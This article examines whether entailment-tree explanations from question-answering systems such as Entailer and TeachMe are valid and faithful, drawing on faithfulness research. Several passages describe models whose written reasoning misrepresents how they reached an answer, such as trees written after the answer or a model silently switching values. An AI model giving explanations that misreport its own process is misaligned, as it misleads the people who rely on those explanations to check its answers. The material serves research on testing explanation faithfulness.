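# Faithfulness of Entailment-Tree Explanations: Whether Each Step Follows and Whether the System Relied on It

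## What an entailment tree is and what it means for a step to follow

An entailment tree explains an answer by arguing for it in small inferences. It starts from a few ordinary-language sentences that are taken as given and combines them, usually two at a time, into new ones until it reaches the answer. Researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, build systems that produce these trees for the questions they answer, most often school science questions. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntailmentBank, the first dataset of trees with several steps. Earlier systems typically supported an answer with a sentence or two of evidence, and the reader had to work out how the evidence led to the answer. A tree shows each step, so someone who finds a wrong answer can look for the faulty sentence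 or inference.

A reader can ask whether each conclusion in a tree follows from the sentences beneath it, and whether the system relied on these inferences to reach its answer. A tree is faithful if the system did rely on them. The two questions are separate, because a system could choose its answer by some other means and then attach an argument whose steps all follow. The answer to the first question also depends on what "follows" means, since researchers and logicians use the word in different senses.

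### The parts of a tree

Suppose a system has to say whether a suit of armour can conduct electricity, and its answer is yes. The question and the answer together make one statement, the hypothesis, which stands at the root of the tree:

- A suit of armour conducts electricity. (hypothesis)
  - A suit of armour is made of metal. (intermediate conclusion)
    - A suit of armour is made of steel. (leaf)
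    - Steel is a metal. (leaf)
  - Metals conduct electricity. (leaf)

Each indented sentence is a premise for the sentence it sits under. The three leaves are sentences the tree does not derive. The intermediate conclusion follows from two of them and then serves as a premise. A step is one inference from a set of premises to a single conclusion, and this tree has two. The conclusion of the lower step is that the armour is made of metal, and the conclusion of the upper step is that it conducts electricity.

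Entailer, the question-answering system of Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), produced the upper step in almost these words. The lower step copies another of their examples, in which a paperclip is made of steel and therefore of metal. Dalvi and colleagues call a tree valid if every sentence with children follows from them, so a tree is valid exactly when each of its steps is valid.

### Deductive validity

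A step is deductively valid if its conclusion is true in every possible case in which its premises are true. The premises need not actually be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* entry contrasts this with an argument whose premises only give good support for its conclusion. For example, if every swan anyone has seen was white and Smoothy is a swan, there is good reason to conclude that Smoothy is white, but Smoothy could still be black.

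Many logicians want the conclusion to follow from the form of the sentences alone, which is stricter than requiring that there be no exceptions. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives the example of "Tom is tall and thin", which formally entails "Tom is tall" because the inference holds whatever "Tom", "tall" and "thin" mean. By contrast, the encyclopedia's inference that Peter is Greg's cousin because he is Greg's mother's brother's son depends on what "cousin" means. It has no possible exceptions, so it meets the definition in terms of possible cases, but a formal proof would need an extra premise about who counts as a cousin.

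The armour tree shows what the strict standard requires. Write *a* for the suit of armour and Made(*x*, *y*) for "*x* is made of *y*". The lower step then becomes:

∃*y* (Made(*a*, *y*) ∧ Steel(*y*)), ∀*y* (Steel(*y*) → Metal(*y*)) ⊢ ∃*y* (Made(*a*, *y*) ∧ Metal(*y*))

In words: the armour is made of something that is steel, and all steel is metal, so the armour is made of something that is metal. This is valid by its form. The upper step does less well. Its premises establish that the armour is made of something that conducts electricity, ∃*y* (Made(*a*, *y*) ∧ Conducts(*y*)). Its conclusion is that the armour itself conducts, Conducts(*a*). To get from one to the other a proof needs a further premise, that whatever is made of a conducting material conducts:

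∀*x* ∀*y* ((Made(*x*, *y*) ∧ Conducts(*y*)) → Conducts(*x*))

An unstated assumption of this kind is a missing premise, and this one has exceptions. If leather straps hold a suit's steel plates apart, every plate conducts but no current runs from the helmet to the foot. The upper step is therefore not deductively valid.

### Textual entailment

Most readers would still accept the upper step, and so do the people who build datasets of such steps. In *BaRDa*, a collection of 3,000 steps labelled valid or invalid, Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord (2023) label nearly the same inference about armour as valid. They count a step as valid if, were the premises true, "a person would reasonably conclude" that the hypothesis is true too. This is textual entailment, the looser of the two standards. It still excludes many steps. When Clark and colleagues replace the second premise with "metal conducts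 heat", they label the step invalid, although all three sentences are true.

MacCartney (2009), in *Natural Language Inference*, gives an example from business news in which the premise is that several airlines in a poll saw their costs grow more than expected, and the conclusion is that some companies in the poll reported cost increases. An ordinary person would accept this inference, even though all the airlines could conceivably have seen their costs rise without reporting it.

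The most widely cited definition comes from Ido Dagan and collaborators, who developed it around a series of competitions in recognising entailment. A text entails a hypothesis, on this definition, if a human reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most probably true. *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) gives counterexamples in both directions. Someone who reads that John entered a million-ticket raffle would infer that John most probably lost, but the sentence leaves open who won. "Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath" does entail that Charles has no extreme fear of bathing, but a reader would be unlikely to think of that. Korman and colleagues propose instead that a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring it, and they drop the words "most probably". Under the revised definition, showing that readers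 typically infer a step's conclusion is not enough to establish that the step follows, because those readers can be wrong.

"Looser" is slightly misleading, because some deductively valid steps fail the test of textual entailment. Contradictory premises deductively entail anything, so the claim that Oswego both is and is not the capital of New York entails that El Paso is the capital of Texas. No reader would draw that conclusion, and the step would be worthless as an explanation.

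Textual entailment also lets readers use what they already know. "There are Algerians in Paris" entails "There are Algerians in France" because readers know that Paris is in France. Korman and colleagues conclude that whether one text entails another depends on who is reading. For example, a chemist can infer "FeSO₄·7H₂O is green" from "ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green", but most other people cannot.

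Once steps form a tree, the choice of standard affects whether the hypothesis follows from the leaves. If every step is deductively valid, it does, however large the tree. Textual entailment doesn't guarantee this, because it is not transitive. Korman and colleagues illustrate this with a long mathematical proof in which each line follows easily from the last, but an ordinary reader could never infer the theorem directly from the axioms. This failure is harmless in a tree, because the tree supplies the intermediate lines. A more serious problem is that uncertainty accumulates across steps. Suppose that all the leaves are true, and that each of three steps goes from true premises to a false conclusion in 5% of cases. The hypothesis can then be false in up to 15% of cases.

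Further information can also undo a textual entailment, whereas a deductively valid step stays valid whatever premises are added. "Bill is so responsible" supports the conclusion that Bill is responsible, until the reader learns that he has just missed the start of a meeting after forgetting to set an alarm again. Similarly, a reader who learned that the steel plates do not touch might withdraw the conclusion about the armour.

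### Why researchers chose the looser standard

Deductive methods need formulas, but people ask and answer questions in sentences. MacCartney points out that research on automated deduction typically assumes the problem is already expressed in a formal language such as first-order logic. Translating English into such a language means parsing the sentence, choosing among the senses of each word and recognising that different wordings can mean the same thing. *Logical Reasoning over Natural Language as Knowledge Representation* (2023), a survey, lists problems with systems that reason over formal language: experts have to encode the knowledge by hand, the systems fail when a needed fact is absent, and they treat symbols with similar meanings as unrelated.

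*Context-theoretic Semantics for Natural Language* (2020) reports that no entrant in the early textual entailment competitions it reviews simply translated both texts into logic and tested whether one formula entailed the other. A 2005 system that applied a theorem prover to simple propositions reached 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing between two answers. At the time, people or hand-built parsers had to supply the formulas, since language models could not yet draft them.

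Even with better translation, generalisations that tolerate exceptions, which linguists call generics, would remain an obstacle. Much everyday and scientific knowledge takes this form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* entry gives the examples "tigers are striped", which is true although a few tigers have no stripes, and "ducks lay eggs", which is true although only mature females do. No ordinary quantifier captures the meaning of generics. "All tigers are striped" is false, and "most" does not work as a general translation because most books are paperbacks, but the generic "books are paperbacks" is false.

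If the formula for "tigers are striped" uses "all", the step to a particular tiger is valid, but one of the tree's leaves is false. If it uses "most", the leaf is true, but the step is no longer deductively valid because this tiger may be an exception. Under textual entailment, the sentence can stay as it is, and a reader may apply it to an ordinary tiger.

Researchers gave up precision. Tafjord and colleagues call the definition of entailment "somewhat imprecise" and say it is a source of noise in their training data. They also warn that their "proofs" lack the guarantees of formal ones. Clark and colleagues add that sensible people sometimes disagree about whether an inference is reasonable.

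### The construction of EntailmentBank

EntailmentBank applies the looser standard. Dalvi and colleagues drew 1,840 questions at random from ARC, a collection of 7,787 multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. One of them asks why astronauts need oxygen in their spacesuit backpacks. The researchers trained three graduate and undergraduate students as annotators, and one of them wrote a tree for each question that leads to the correct answer.

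A retrieval program picked a pool of possibly relevant facts from WorldTree, an existing corpus of elementary science and general knowledge. An annotator marked the facts likely to be useful, then typically worked upwards from the leaves, writing intermediate conclusions until one answered the question. The annotator could also write facts that were missing from the pool. A different author then reviewed every step and suggested edits. The whole process took about 20 minutes per question, or roughly 600 paid hours in all.

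The annotators worked to five rules:

- Each step had to be an entailment, meaning a conclusion that "a person would typically infer" from the sentences directly beneath it.
- Each step had to make only one inference, such as applying a single rule or joining two facts.
- The tree had to be explicit, with the informal goal of including everything a young child would need to know to answer the question.
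- Simpler facts had to build up into more complex conclusions.
- The root had to state the question and its answer.

The explicitness rule limits how much a reader may fill in. For example, a tree about Algerians in France would have to include a leaf stating that Paris is in France. The limit is informal, though, so an annotator could reasonably leave out the principle that things made of conducting materials conduct.

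The finished trees contain 5,881 steps, an average of 3.2 per tree. The paper's introduction gives the average as 2.7, but 3.2 matches the totals and also appears in *METGEN* (2022), a later paper on generating trees. A typical step has two premises. Half the trees have one or two steps, and the rest have three to seventeen. Researchers also use these human-written trees as gold trees, the references for scoring the trees that models generate.

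Dalvi and colleagues sorted 100 randomly chosen steps into six types of inference. In *substitution*, one term replaces another. For example, a reflective object reflects the light that hits it, and a mirror is a kind of reflective object, so a mirror reflects the light that hits it. The lower step of the armour tree likewise replaces "steel" with "metal". In *inference from a rule*, one premise states a general rule and the other a case of it. For instance, species that resemble each other may share an ancestor, and rhinoceroses and horses resemble each other, so they might share one. About a third of all steps needed a rule specific to the subject.

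A third type, *inferring a class from properties*, shows that the dataset relies on readers to interpret premises charitably. For example, compounds consist of at least two elements in chemical combination, and sodium chloride consists of two, so sodium chloride is a kind of compound. This follows if the first premise is a definition, which is how a reader who knows some chemistry will take it. If the premise only describes compounds, the conclusion does not strictly follow, because other things might share the property.

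EntailmentBank's annotators tried to write good steps and a reviewer checked them, so the dataset contains only steps they judged to be good. This suits training a model to write trees, but a model trained to judge them would see no invalid steps and could match every label by marking every step valid. To get negative examples for training Entailer, Tafjord and colleagues had an early version of the system generate arguments for the wrong answers to EntailmentBank's questions and asked crowdworkers to judge the facts and the inferences separately.

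## Valid, true, believed and relied on: four properties of a tree

An argument can fail because a fact is false or because an inference is invalid. A tree can also misrepresent the system that produced it, and a reader who checks only the sentences will miss this. That makes four properties to keep apart:

- The steps are valid: each conclusion follows from the premises directly beneath it.
- The leaves are true.
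- The system affirms the leaves and the steps. Asked whether a leaf is true or a step valid, it answers yes.
- The system relied on the leaves and steps to reach its answer, which makes the tree faithful.

For practical purposes, Tafjord and colleagues say that a model believes a statement if it answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true. They note that a stricter definition could also require the model to answer "yes" to paraphrases and consequences of the statement. They also acknowledge that a model sometimes answers "yes" to two contradictory statements, and then it is unclear what it believes.

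### The armour tree with one property missing

Suppose a system affirms every leaf and step of the armour tree and reached its answer by reasoning through them. All four properties then hold by the standard of textual entailment. A small change can remove any one of them.

Replacing "metals conduct electricity" with the true but irrelevant "metals conduct heat" makes the upper step invalid. The tree keeps its other three properties if the system accepts the step and reasons through it anyway. This mistake is realistic, since Clark and colleagues noticed that models tend to accept a step when all the sentences in it are true.

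If copper replaces steel in the two lower leaves, both steps remain valid, but the leaf "a suit of armour is made of copper" is false. A system that affirms this leaf and reasons from it still gets the right answer, so a right answer does not show that the leaves are true.

A system can also use a leaf that it does not affirm. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) describes a system that must pick its premises from a list of facts supplied with the question. Suppose the list includes "steel is a metal" and the system reasons from it, but the underlying language model answers "no" when asked, without the list, whether steel is a metal. The tree is then valid, true and faithful, even though the system does not affirm one of its leaves. This case depends on the simple test for belief. On the view that believing something means acting as if it were true,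 a system that reasons from a sentence arguably does believe it.

The system could produce the same tree without relying on it. Suppose the question and its answer were in its training data, and it recalled the answer and then wrote the tree. Every sentence would be the same, so reading the tree would not reveal the difference.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which researchers often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. For example, a program trained on human-written explanations to describe another model's decisions may well produce plausible explanations, but nothing guarantees that they are faithful. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that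 a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning the model never used.

A useful explanation can be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would do better at their task by trusting the answers with sensible-looking highlights, although the highlights never show what the model used.

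They conclude that human judgements of an explanation's quality measure plausibility and cannot test faithfulness. Anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also rule out human-written reference labels, because these reflect what the model should have done, while a faithful explanation of a wrong answer has to show what the model did. So neither a close match with a gold tree nor a reader's agreement that every step follows shows that the tree is faithful.

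In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models were any better at picking out the important steps in a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. To measure how much a step mattered, they had the model finish the problem 50 times from each point in the reasoning. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote, in nearly the same words, that it might have made an error. The first statement did not change its chance of reaching its final answer, but the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. Capable models identified the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of the best score that the noise in the measurements allowed.

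### Three assumptions behind tests of faithfulness

Testing faithfulness means comparing an explanation with a reasoning process that nobody has written down. Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind the existing tests and leave the merits of each for others to debate:

1. Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. A method of explanation therefore fails if it explains two models differently although they make the same decisions. An explanation also fails if following it leads to different decisions from the model's.
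2. A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method therefore fails if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs.
3. Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. This supports tests that delete the parts an explanation marks as important and check whether the decision changes.

The first assumption is doubtful. If one calculator adds numbers and another looks up sums in a table, they will agree on every sum in the table. The second is more useful for trees, since a system that derives its answer about a suit of armour should produce a similar tree for a steel helmet. But if the system memorised one answer and derived the other, the correct explanations would differ. The third assumption suits heat maps, which score each word of the input separately, but it fits trees badly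 because the premises of a step work together. For example, "steel is a metal" contributes nothing to the armour tree unless the armour is made of steel.

### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Researchers have mostly used these assumptions to find a counterexample and declare a method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive. An explanation simplifies the model's reasoning and loses information, so the two will differ on some inputs, and a yes-or-no standard would reject almost every method. They want a way to say that a method is *sufficiently* faithful to be useful for a particular model and task, or for a particular range of inputs. For instance, a system's trees might be a good guide to how it answers questions about materials but not about animals.

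*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* still took this graded view in 2026, but there is no agreed scale. Sun (2026) writes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that designing reliable measures remains a challenge.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, propose one for chains of thought. For each step *A*ᵢ they identify a minimal set of earlier steps, σ(*A*ᵢ), that together with the question supports it, much as premises support a conclusion in a tree. They then measure how much the remaining earlier steps affect the model's prediction of *A*ᵢ, given the question *q* and the supporting steps:

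*I*(*A*ᵢ ; other earlier steps | *q*, σ(*A*ᵢ))

This quantity, the conditional mutual information, is zero if the other steps make no difference. *D*₁ is its sum over all the steps and the final answer, and measures the dependence that the stated support does not account for. *D*₂ is the corresponding sum of *I*(*A*ᵢ ; σ(*A*ᵢ) | *q*), the term for the supporting steps. The unfaithful share is *D*₁ / (*D*₁ + *D*₂).

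Both sums take the question as given, so neither counts information the model takes directly from the question. A model that ignored its written steps and answered directly from the question could therefore go undetected. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats this shortcut as the defining case of unfaithful reasoning and requires the question to influence the answer through the written steps.

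### Whether a valid tree is a faithful one

Every step in a tree can follow even if the system did not reason that way. EntailmentBank's annotators knew the answer before they wrote each tree. The models that Dalvi and colleagues trained on these trees, called EntailmentWriters, also receive the answer, as part of the hypothesis they take as input. The resulting tree therefore played no part in choosing the answer, even if it is valid. *Faithful Question Answering with Monte-Carlo Planning* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) accordingly describes the original task as reconstructing trees post hoc.

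A model that writes its tree before its answer does not necessarily rely on the tree. Creswell and Shanahan extended an EntailmentWriter to give an answer after its tree, and tested it on true-or-false logic problems. They then removed the facts from each problem, leaving only the general rules, which made a valid derivation impossible. Its accuracy was about 53% with or without the facts. Another model, trained to write a proof and then an answer, dropped only from about 65% to 61%. Their own system, which has to answer from the last sentence it derived, dropped from 78% to 30%, mainly because it detected that it could not answer.

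A similar test paired each EntailmentBank question with facts from an unrelated question. EntailmentWriter answered 23% correctly and the proof-then-answer model 30%. This is weak evidence of shortcuts, because guessing among four options would get 25%.

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, study a case simple enough to separate validity from reliance completely. They trained small neural networks on chains such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, in arithmetic where numbers wrap around after 96. A network could compute the last number from the middle expression or directly from the first, and every step would be correct either way. To find out which, they changed the middle expression. If 18 becomes 30, a network that relies on this step should answer 11, and one that skips it should still answer 96. Networks trained on chains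 with few or no errors relied on the middle expression, but networks learned to ignore it when too many of the training chains had a wrong number there.

Conversely, a faithful tree can contain an invalid step. Suppose a system uses the fact that metals conduct heat to infer that armour conducts electricity. A tree containing that step is faithful, and a corrected tree would misrepresent the system. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that faithful reasoning need not be correct, since a model can reason badly. Yet they include correct reasoning among four criteria that they call jointly necessary for faithfulness. The first position is better, because under the second no explanation of a reasoning error could be faithful.

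Validity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. An invalid step also doesn't show that the system reasoned badly. Barez and colleagues describe a model that writes that the hypotenuse of a triangle is 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without mentioning the change. Someone who finds "metals conduct heat" in the armour tree likewise cannot tell whether the system made a bad inference or misreported a good one. The correctness of the answer is not much help either, since Liu and colleagues found only weak or inconsistent links between it and their measure of unfaithfulness.

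### When the tree is the procedure

Defenders of validity can reply that it matters when the system chooses its answer by building the tree. Entailer, for example, builds a tree for each candidate answer and picks the answer whose tree scores highest, so an invalid step in that tree is a fault in how the system chose its answer. Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 questions that Entailer got wrong although the same model got them right when it answered directly. They attributed 47% of these failures to faulty reasoning, 33% to false beliefs, and the rest to problems with the questions.

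This is a good reason to check the steps of such a system, but validity and faithfulness remain distinct. A winning tree with an invalid step still shows how the answer won, so a reader can use it to find the fault. Also, Entailer keeps a step because its own model scores the step as valid, so the steps it keeps are valid only as far as those scores are right.

A system's design alone does not prove that it relied on its explanation, either. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to test like any other. For example, some researchers had treated attention weights, which control how strongly a model draws on each part of its input, as a built-in explanation, but later studies cast doubt on this.

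### What different authors mean by "faithful"

Authors who write about trees use "faithful" and "truthful" for several of these properties:

| Source | Term | Meaning | Nearest property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacovi and Goldberg | faithful | the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction | relied on |
| Tafjord and colleagues | faithful | the answer follows from the chain | valid |
| Tafjord and colleagues | truthful | the chain reflects the system's own beliefs | affirmed |
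| Clark and colleagues | truthful | the system's statements are factually correct | true |
| Creswell and Shanahan | faithful | the system's "underlying computations mirror standard definitions of logical validity" | valid and relied on |
| Hong and colleagues | faithful | the tree's final conclusion supports the selected answer | valid, for the last link only |

The same three researchers wrote the Entailer and BaRDa papers, so their use of "truthful" changed within about a year. "Faithful" also changes meaning within the Entailer paper. Tafjord and colleagues report that they lose the guarantee of faithfulness when they let the system pick whichever it is more confident in, its best tree or its direct answer. The system picked an answer other than the one with the best tree for 16.8% of the questions in one test set and 14.2% in another. The steps of the trees follow as well as they did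 before, so "faithful" here has to mean that the tree explains why the system chose its answer.

Hong and colleagues use "hypothesis faithfulness" to mean that a tree's conclusion supports the selected answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A tree can have this property even if most of its steps are invalid. In their study, three students rated trees for 50 questions. They judged that GPT-3's conclusions supported its answers 72% of the time, but that only 23% of its steps were valid. The ratings do not show whether GPT-3 relied on any of those steps.

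In research on hallucination (models producing unsupported content), "faithful" can mean that the output matches what the user supplied. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that many researchers confuse this sense with faithfulness to the model's own decision process.

Even researchers studying that process measure different things. In a common experiment, they insert a hint about the answer into the question and then examine the model's written reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that mentions the hint from reasoning that shows the answer depended on it, and finds that the choice of definition greatly affects the results.

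## When the tree selects the answer

Tafjord and colleagues argue that Entailer's trees are faithful because the system chooses the candidate answer whose tree scores highest, so the tree a user sees is the one that decided the answer. The argument works for the program that compares the trees but is weaker for the neural network that scores them. One way to test it for the network is to change a premise and see whether the answer changes.

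### How Entailer scores a tree

Tafjord and colleagues trained a version of the T5 language model, with 11 billion parameters, to do three jobs: propose premises for a hypothesis, judge whether a sentence is true, and judge whether a step is valid regardless of whether its premises are true. Each judgement is a score from 0 to 1, the probability that the network gives to the output "true". A conventional program calls the network and handles the scores:

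1. It turns each answer option into a hypothesis, such as "a suit of armour conducts electricity" or "a wooden spoon conducts electricity".
2. It has the network propose six sets of premises for each hypothesis.
3. It has the network score every premise and every step. It discards a set if any of these scores is below 0.5, and keeps the set with the best product of scores.
4. It treats each premise as a new hypothesis and looks for premises beneath it, down to a depth of three steps.
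5. It picks the answer whose finished tree has the highest score.

Every sentence has a direct score, which the network gives when it judges the sentence without any premises. A sentence *N* with premises *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ beneath it also has a proof score:

proof(*N*) = step score × score(*p*₁) × … × score(*p*ₙ)

score(*N*) = the higher of direct(*N*) and proof(*N*)

Suppose the network gives a direct score of 0.60 to the hypothesis that a suit of armour conducts electricity. It then generates two premises, that a suit of armour is made of metal (0.95) and that metals conduct electricity (0.97), and scores the step from them to the hypothesis at 0.96. The proof score is 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.96 = 0.88, well above 0.60. These numbers are invented, but Tafjord and colleagues use this hypothesis to show where trees help, because Entailer's confidence was high for both premises but not for the hypothesis.

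The program next tries to support the premises. Suppose the network generates the premises that the armour is made of steel (0.98) and that steel is a metal (0.99), and scores this step at 0.99. The product is 0.96, which is higher than the direct score of 0.95, so the program keeps the lower step and the score of the whole tree rises to 0.89. If the network had scored "a suit of armour is made of steel" at only 0.90, the product would have been 0.88, and the program would have dropped the lower step and left "a suit of armour is made of metal" as a leaf. A leaf is therefore either a sentence at the depth limit or one for which the program found no argument that scored higher than the network's direct score, and it need not be a basic fact.

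The program keeps the higher of the two scores except at the root, where it always returns the proof score, even if the direct score is higher. This exception appears only in the paper's appendix. Suppose the network gave "a wooden spoon conducts electricity" a direct score of 0.93, but the best tree the program found for it scored 0.70. Lower in a tree, the program would keep the 0.93 and discard the proof. At the root it keeps the 0.70, and the spoon loses to the armour's 0.89. Without the exception, the spoon would win on a direct score that no tree explains.

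### Accuracy and the combined mode

Tafjord and colleagues tested Entailer on 500 questions from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and 557 from QuaRTz, which asks how one quantity affects another. They did not train it on either set. Entailer answered 75.2% and 75.4% correctly, and the same network answering directly got 75.2% and 74.1%, so choosing answers by tree did not reduce accuracy. It was slow, though, taking about six minutes for a question with four options. These scores are dated, and they were not the best even in 2022, when PaLM, a far larger model, reached 91.0% on OpenBookQA with worked examples in its prompt.

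Choosing by tree changes many of Entailer's answers, but accuracy stays equal because the changes are for the worse about as often as for the better. Results from the combined mode, which takes the more confident of the tree's answer and the direct one, show how often the two differ. In this mode, the chosen answer lacked the best-scoring tree on 16.8% of the 500 OpenBookQA questions and 14.2% of the 557 from QuaRTz. This can happen only where the two methods disagree, so they disagreed on at least 84 OpenBookQA questions and 79 QuaRTz questions.

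The combined mode was not significantly more accurate. It would choose the wooden spoon because the spoon's direct score of 0.93 is higher than every other score, and any tree it showed for the spoon would have played no part in the choice.

The lower steps of a tree seem to contribute less to accuracy than the top one. About two-thirds of the trees for OpenBookQA had more than one level, but limiting every tree to a single step did not significantly change accuracy. The deeper steps may still show more of what the network accepts.

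### The argument for faithfulness by construction

Tafjord and colleagues make their argument in one clause: the selected answer is "by definition" the one with the highest-scoring proof. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. A candidate's score depends only on the scores of the leaves and steps in its tree.
2. The program chooses the candidate with the highest score.
3. The user sees that candidate's tree.
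4. Therefore, the tree shows why the system chose the answer.

Statements 1 to 3 are true of the program as long as it keeps the exception at the root and does not run in the combined mode. If "why the system chose the answer" means the comparison the program made, the conclusion also follows.

Entailer's tree already has more influence on the answer than EntailmentWriter's, which is written after the answer and so cannot change it. If the network scored "metals conduct electricity" at 0.55 instead of 0.97, the score of the armour's tree would fall from 0.89 to 0.51, and Entailer might choose a different answer.

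But a reader is likely to also take the tree to show that the system inferred the conclusion from these facts. That is true only if the network's scores depend on what the sentences mean and on whether the conclusion follows from them, and nothing in the program guarantees that they do.

### What the scores can hide

The tree does not describe how the network arrived at any of its scores. Step scores are especially open to doubt, because the network's input includes the conclusion when it scores a step. The network may share the tendency Clark and colleagues noticed to accept steps whose sentences are all true. If it does, and it already treats the claim that armour conducts electricity as true, it may score the top step higher for that reason. The direct answer would then influence the choice through the step score, even though the program ignores the direct score at the root.

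*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) gives an example of a hidden influence in TeachMe, a later system that uses Entailer's network and adds a memory of facts that users have supplied. One question asked which of several things breathes water with gills. TeachMe at first chose salmon, with a faulty tree for penguins scoring close behind. After users had taught it some facts, it retrieved one of them, that animals can use magnetic patterns to navigate, and added it to the network's input. The fact has nothing to do with gills, but it shifted the scores slightly, and the penguin tree won. A sentence in the input can thus change the answer without being a premise of the winning tree. Entailer's own tests supplied no extra facts of this kind, but they relied on the same sort of score.

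A premise can also restate the hypothesis, which brings the network's direct answer back into the tree. Suppose the network supports "a suit of armour conducts electricity" with "electricity can flow through a suit of armour" and an uncontroversial second fact. It will probably score the restatement at about 0.60, as it did the hypothesis, and score the second fact and the step close to 1. The tree's score is then also about 0.60. The program has used the tree to choose the answer, but the tree only rewords the network's direct judgement. Tafjord and colleagues found that near-repetitions of this kind accounted for 20% of the failures they analysed, but they did not report how common such trees are among correct answers.

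Entailer also writes trees for false answers. The early version that supplied negative training examples produced some kind of argument for each of 3,939 wrong answers. For example, it supported "a rabbit has six legs" with the premises that a rabbit is an animal and that animals have six legs. So the existence of a tree is no evidence for its answer, and the choice between answers depends on the scores. A reader who sees only the winning tree cannot tell whether it beat the next one by 0.40 or by 0.01. To explain why it chose salmon over penguins, Entailer would have to show both trees with their scores.

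These points limit the argument for faithfulness by construction without refuting it. An Entailer tree faithfully shows how the program combined the network's judgements, but not how the network made them. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's recommendation to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. A tree with many short, specific steps leaves less unexplained than one that restates the hypothesis.

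Creswell and Shanahan also argue from how their system is built, but their argument rests on what information each part is given. A selection model is given the question and picks sentences from the supplied facts by number, so it can hardly invent any. An inference model is given only the selected sentences and writes what follows from them. Because it doesn't have the question, it can't write the answer first and present it as a conclusion. A third model is given the question and the latest conclusion, and determines whether the conclusion is enough to answer the question. If so, it chooses the option that most closely matches the conclusion, this time without the question.

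This keeps the answer from shaping the reasoning, which can happen in Entailer because its network is given the answer before it proposes premises. The inferences can still be invalid, and Creswell and Shanahan acknowledge that the inference model may draw a nonsensical conclusion from two unrelated sentences. Their design also needs someone to supply the relevant facts, whereas Entailer can use what its network has learned.

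### What changing a premise can show

Arguments from a system's design don't establish what happens inside its neural network, so researchers also run experiments. They change part of the stated reasoning, keep the question the same, and see whether the answer changes. For explanations that mark the important words in an input, they delete those words or test how well those words alone produce the same decision.

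A tree allows more precise tests because its premises are whole sentences with logical consequences. An experimenter could delete "a suit of armour is made of metal", change it to "a suit of armour is sometimes made of metal", or replace it with "a suit of armour is made of wood".

Deleting a premise gives the result that is hardest to interpret. If the answer stays the same, the system may have ignored the premise, or it may have relied on it and then found another argument. Entailer is built to find alternatives, since it samples six sets of premises for each hypothesis. Slightly altering a premise can also give an unclear result, because the conclusion may remain just as reasonable.

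Replacing a premise is more informative if the new premise implies a particular new answer. A system that relies on the premise about wood should now deny that the armour conducts electricity. If the answer changes to one the new premise does not imply, the edit may only have disrupted the system.

A successful replacement shows that the system uses the new premise when someone inserts it, but the system may still have reached its original answer in another way.

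### Tests on entailment trees

Entailer's evaluation measured its accuracy and collected human ratings of its explanations, but did not alter premises. Creswell and Shanahan came closer to such a test by giving each EntailmentBank question the facts from an unrelated question. The other two models fell to around the level of guessing, while Creswell and Shanahan's own system fell from 72.4% to 9.4%. It can score below the level of guessing because it can decline to answer. This is good evidence that the system needs the supplied facts, but it does not show which steps of a tree matter, because the swap replaces all the facts at once.

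TeachMe allows smaller changes. A user who disagrees with an answer can reject a premise or add a missing one, and the system then tries again. In one example, TeachMe answers that a magnet can attract a penny because a penny is made of magnetic metal. When the user objects that a penny is made of copper, TeachMe accepts the correction but keeps its answer, now using the premise that a magnet can attract copper. The answer changes only when the user rejects that premise too. The first correction removed a stated reason without changing the answer, so a single deletion is hard to interpret.

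Dalvi Mishra and colleagues had eight people from their own organisation teach TeachMe to answer five questions that it had got wrong. After an average of 2.7 corrections per question, it answered 97% correctly. This is weak evidence of reliance, because users could keep making corrections until the answer came out right. Accuracy also rose from 38% to 55% on 26 further questions on the same topics, which the users did not see. This is better evidence, because it shows that the taught facts affected later answers.

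They did not always do so as reasons, however. In a larger experiment with simulated users, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined 50 answers that had changed from wrong to right:

| What the winning tree used | Share of the 50 answers |
|---|---|
| The key fact for the question | 28% |
| Another relevant fact | 28% |
| A remotely related fact | 20% |
| An irrelevant fact that shared words with the question, in an incoherent tree | 24% |

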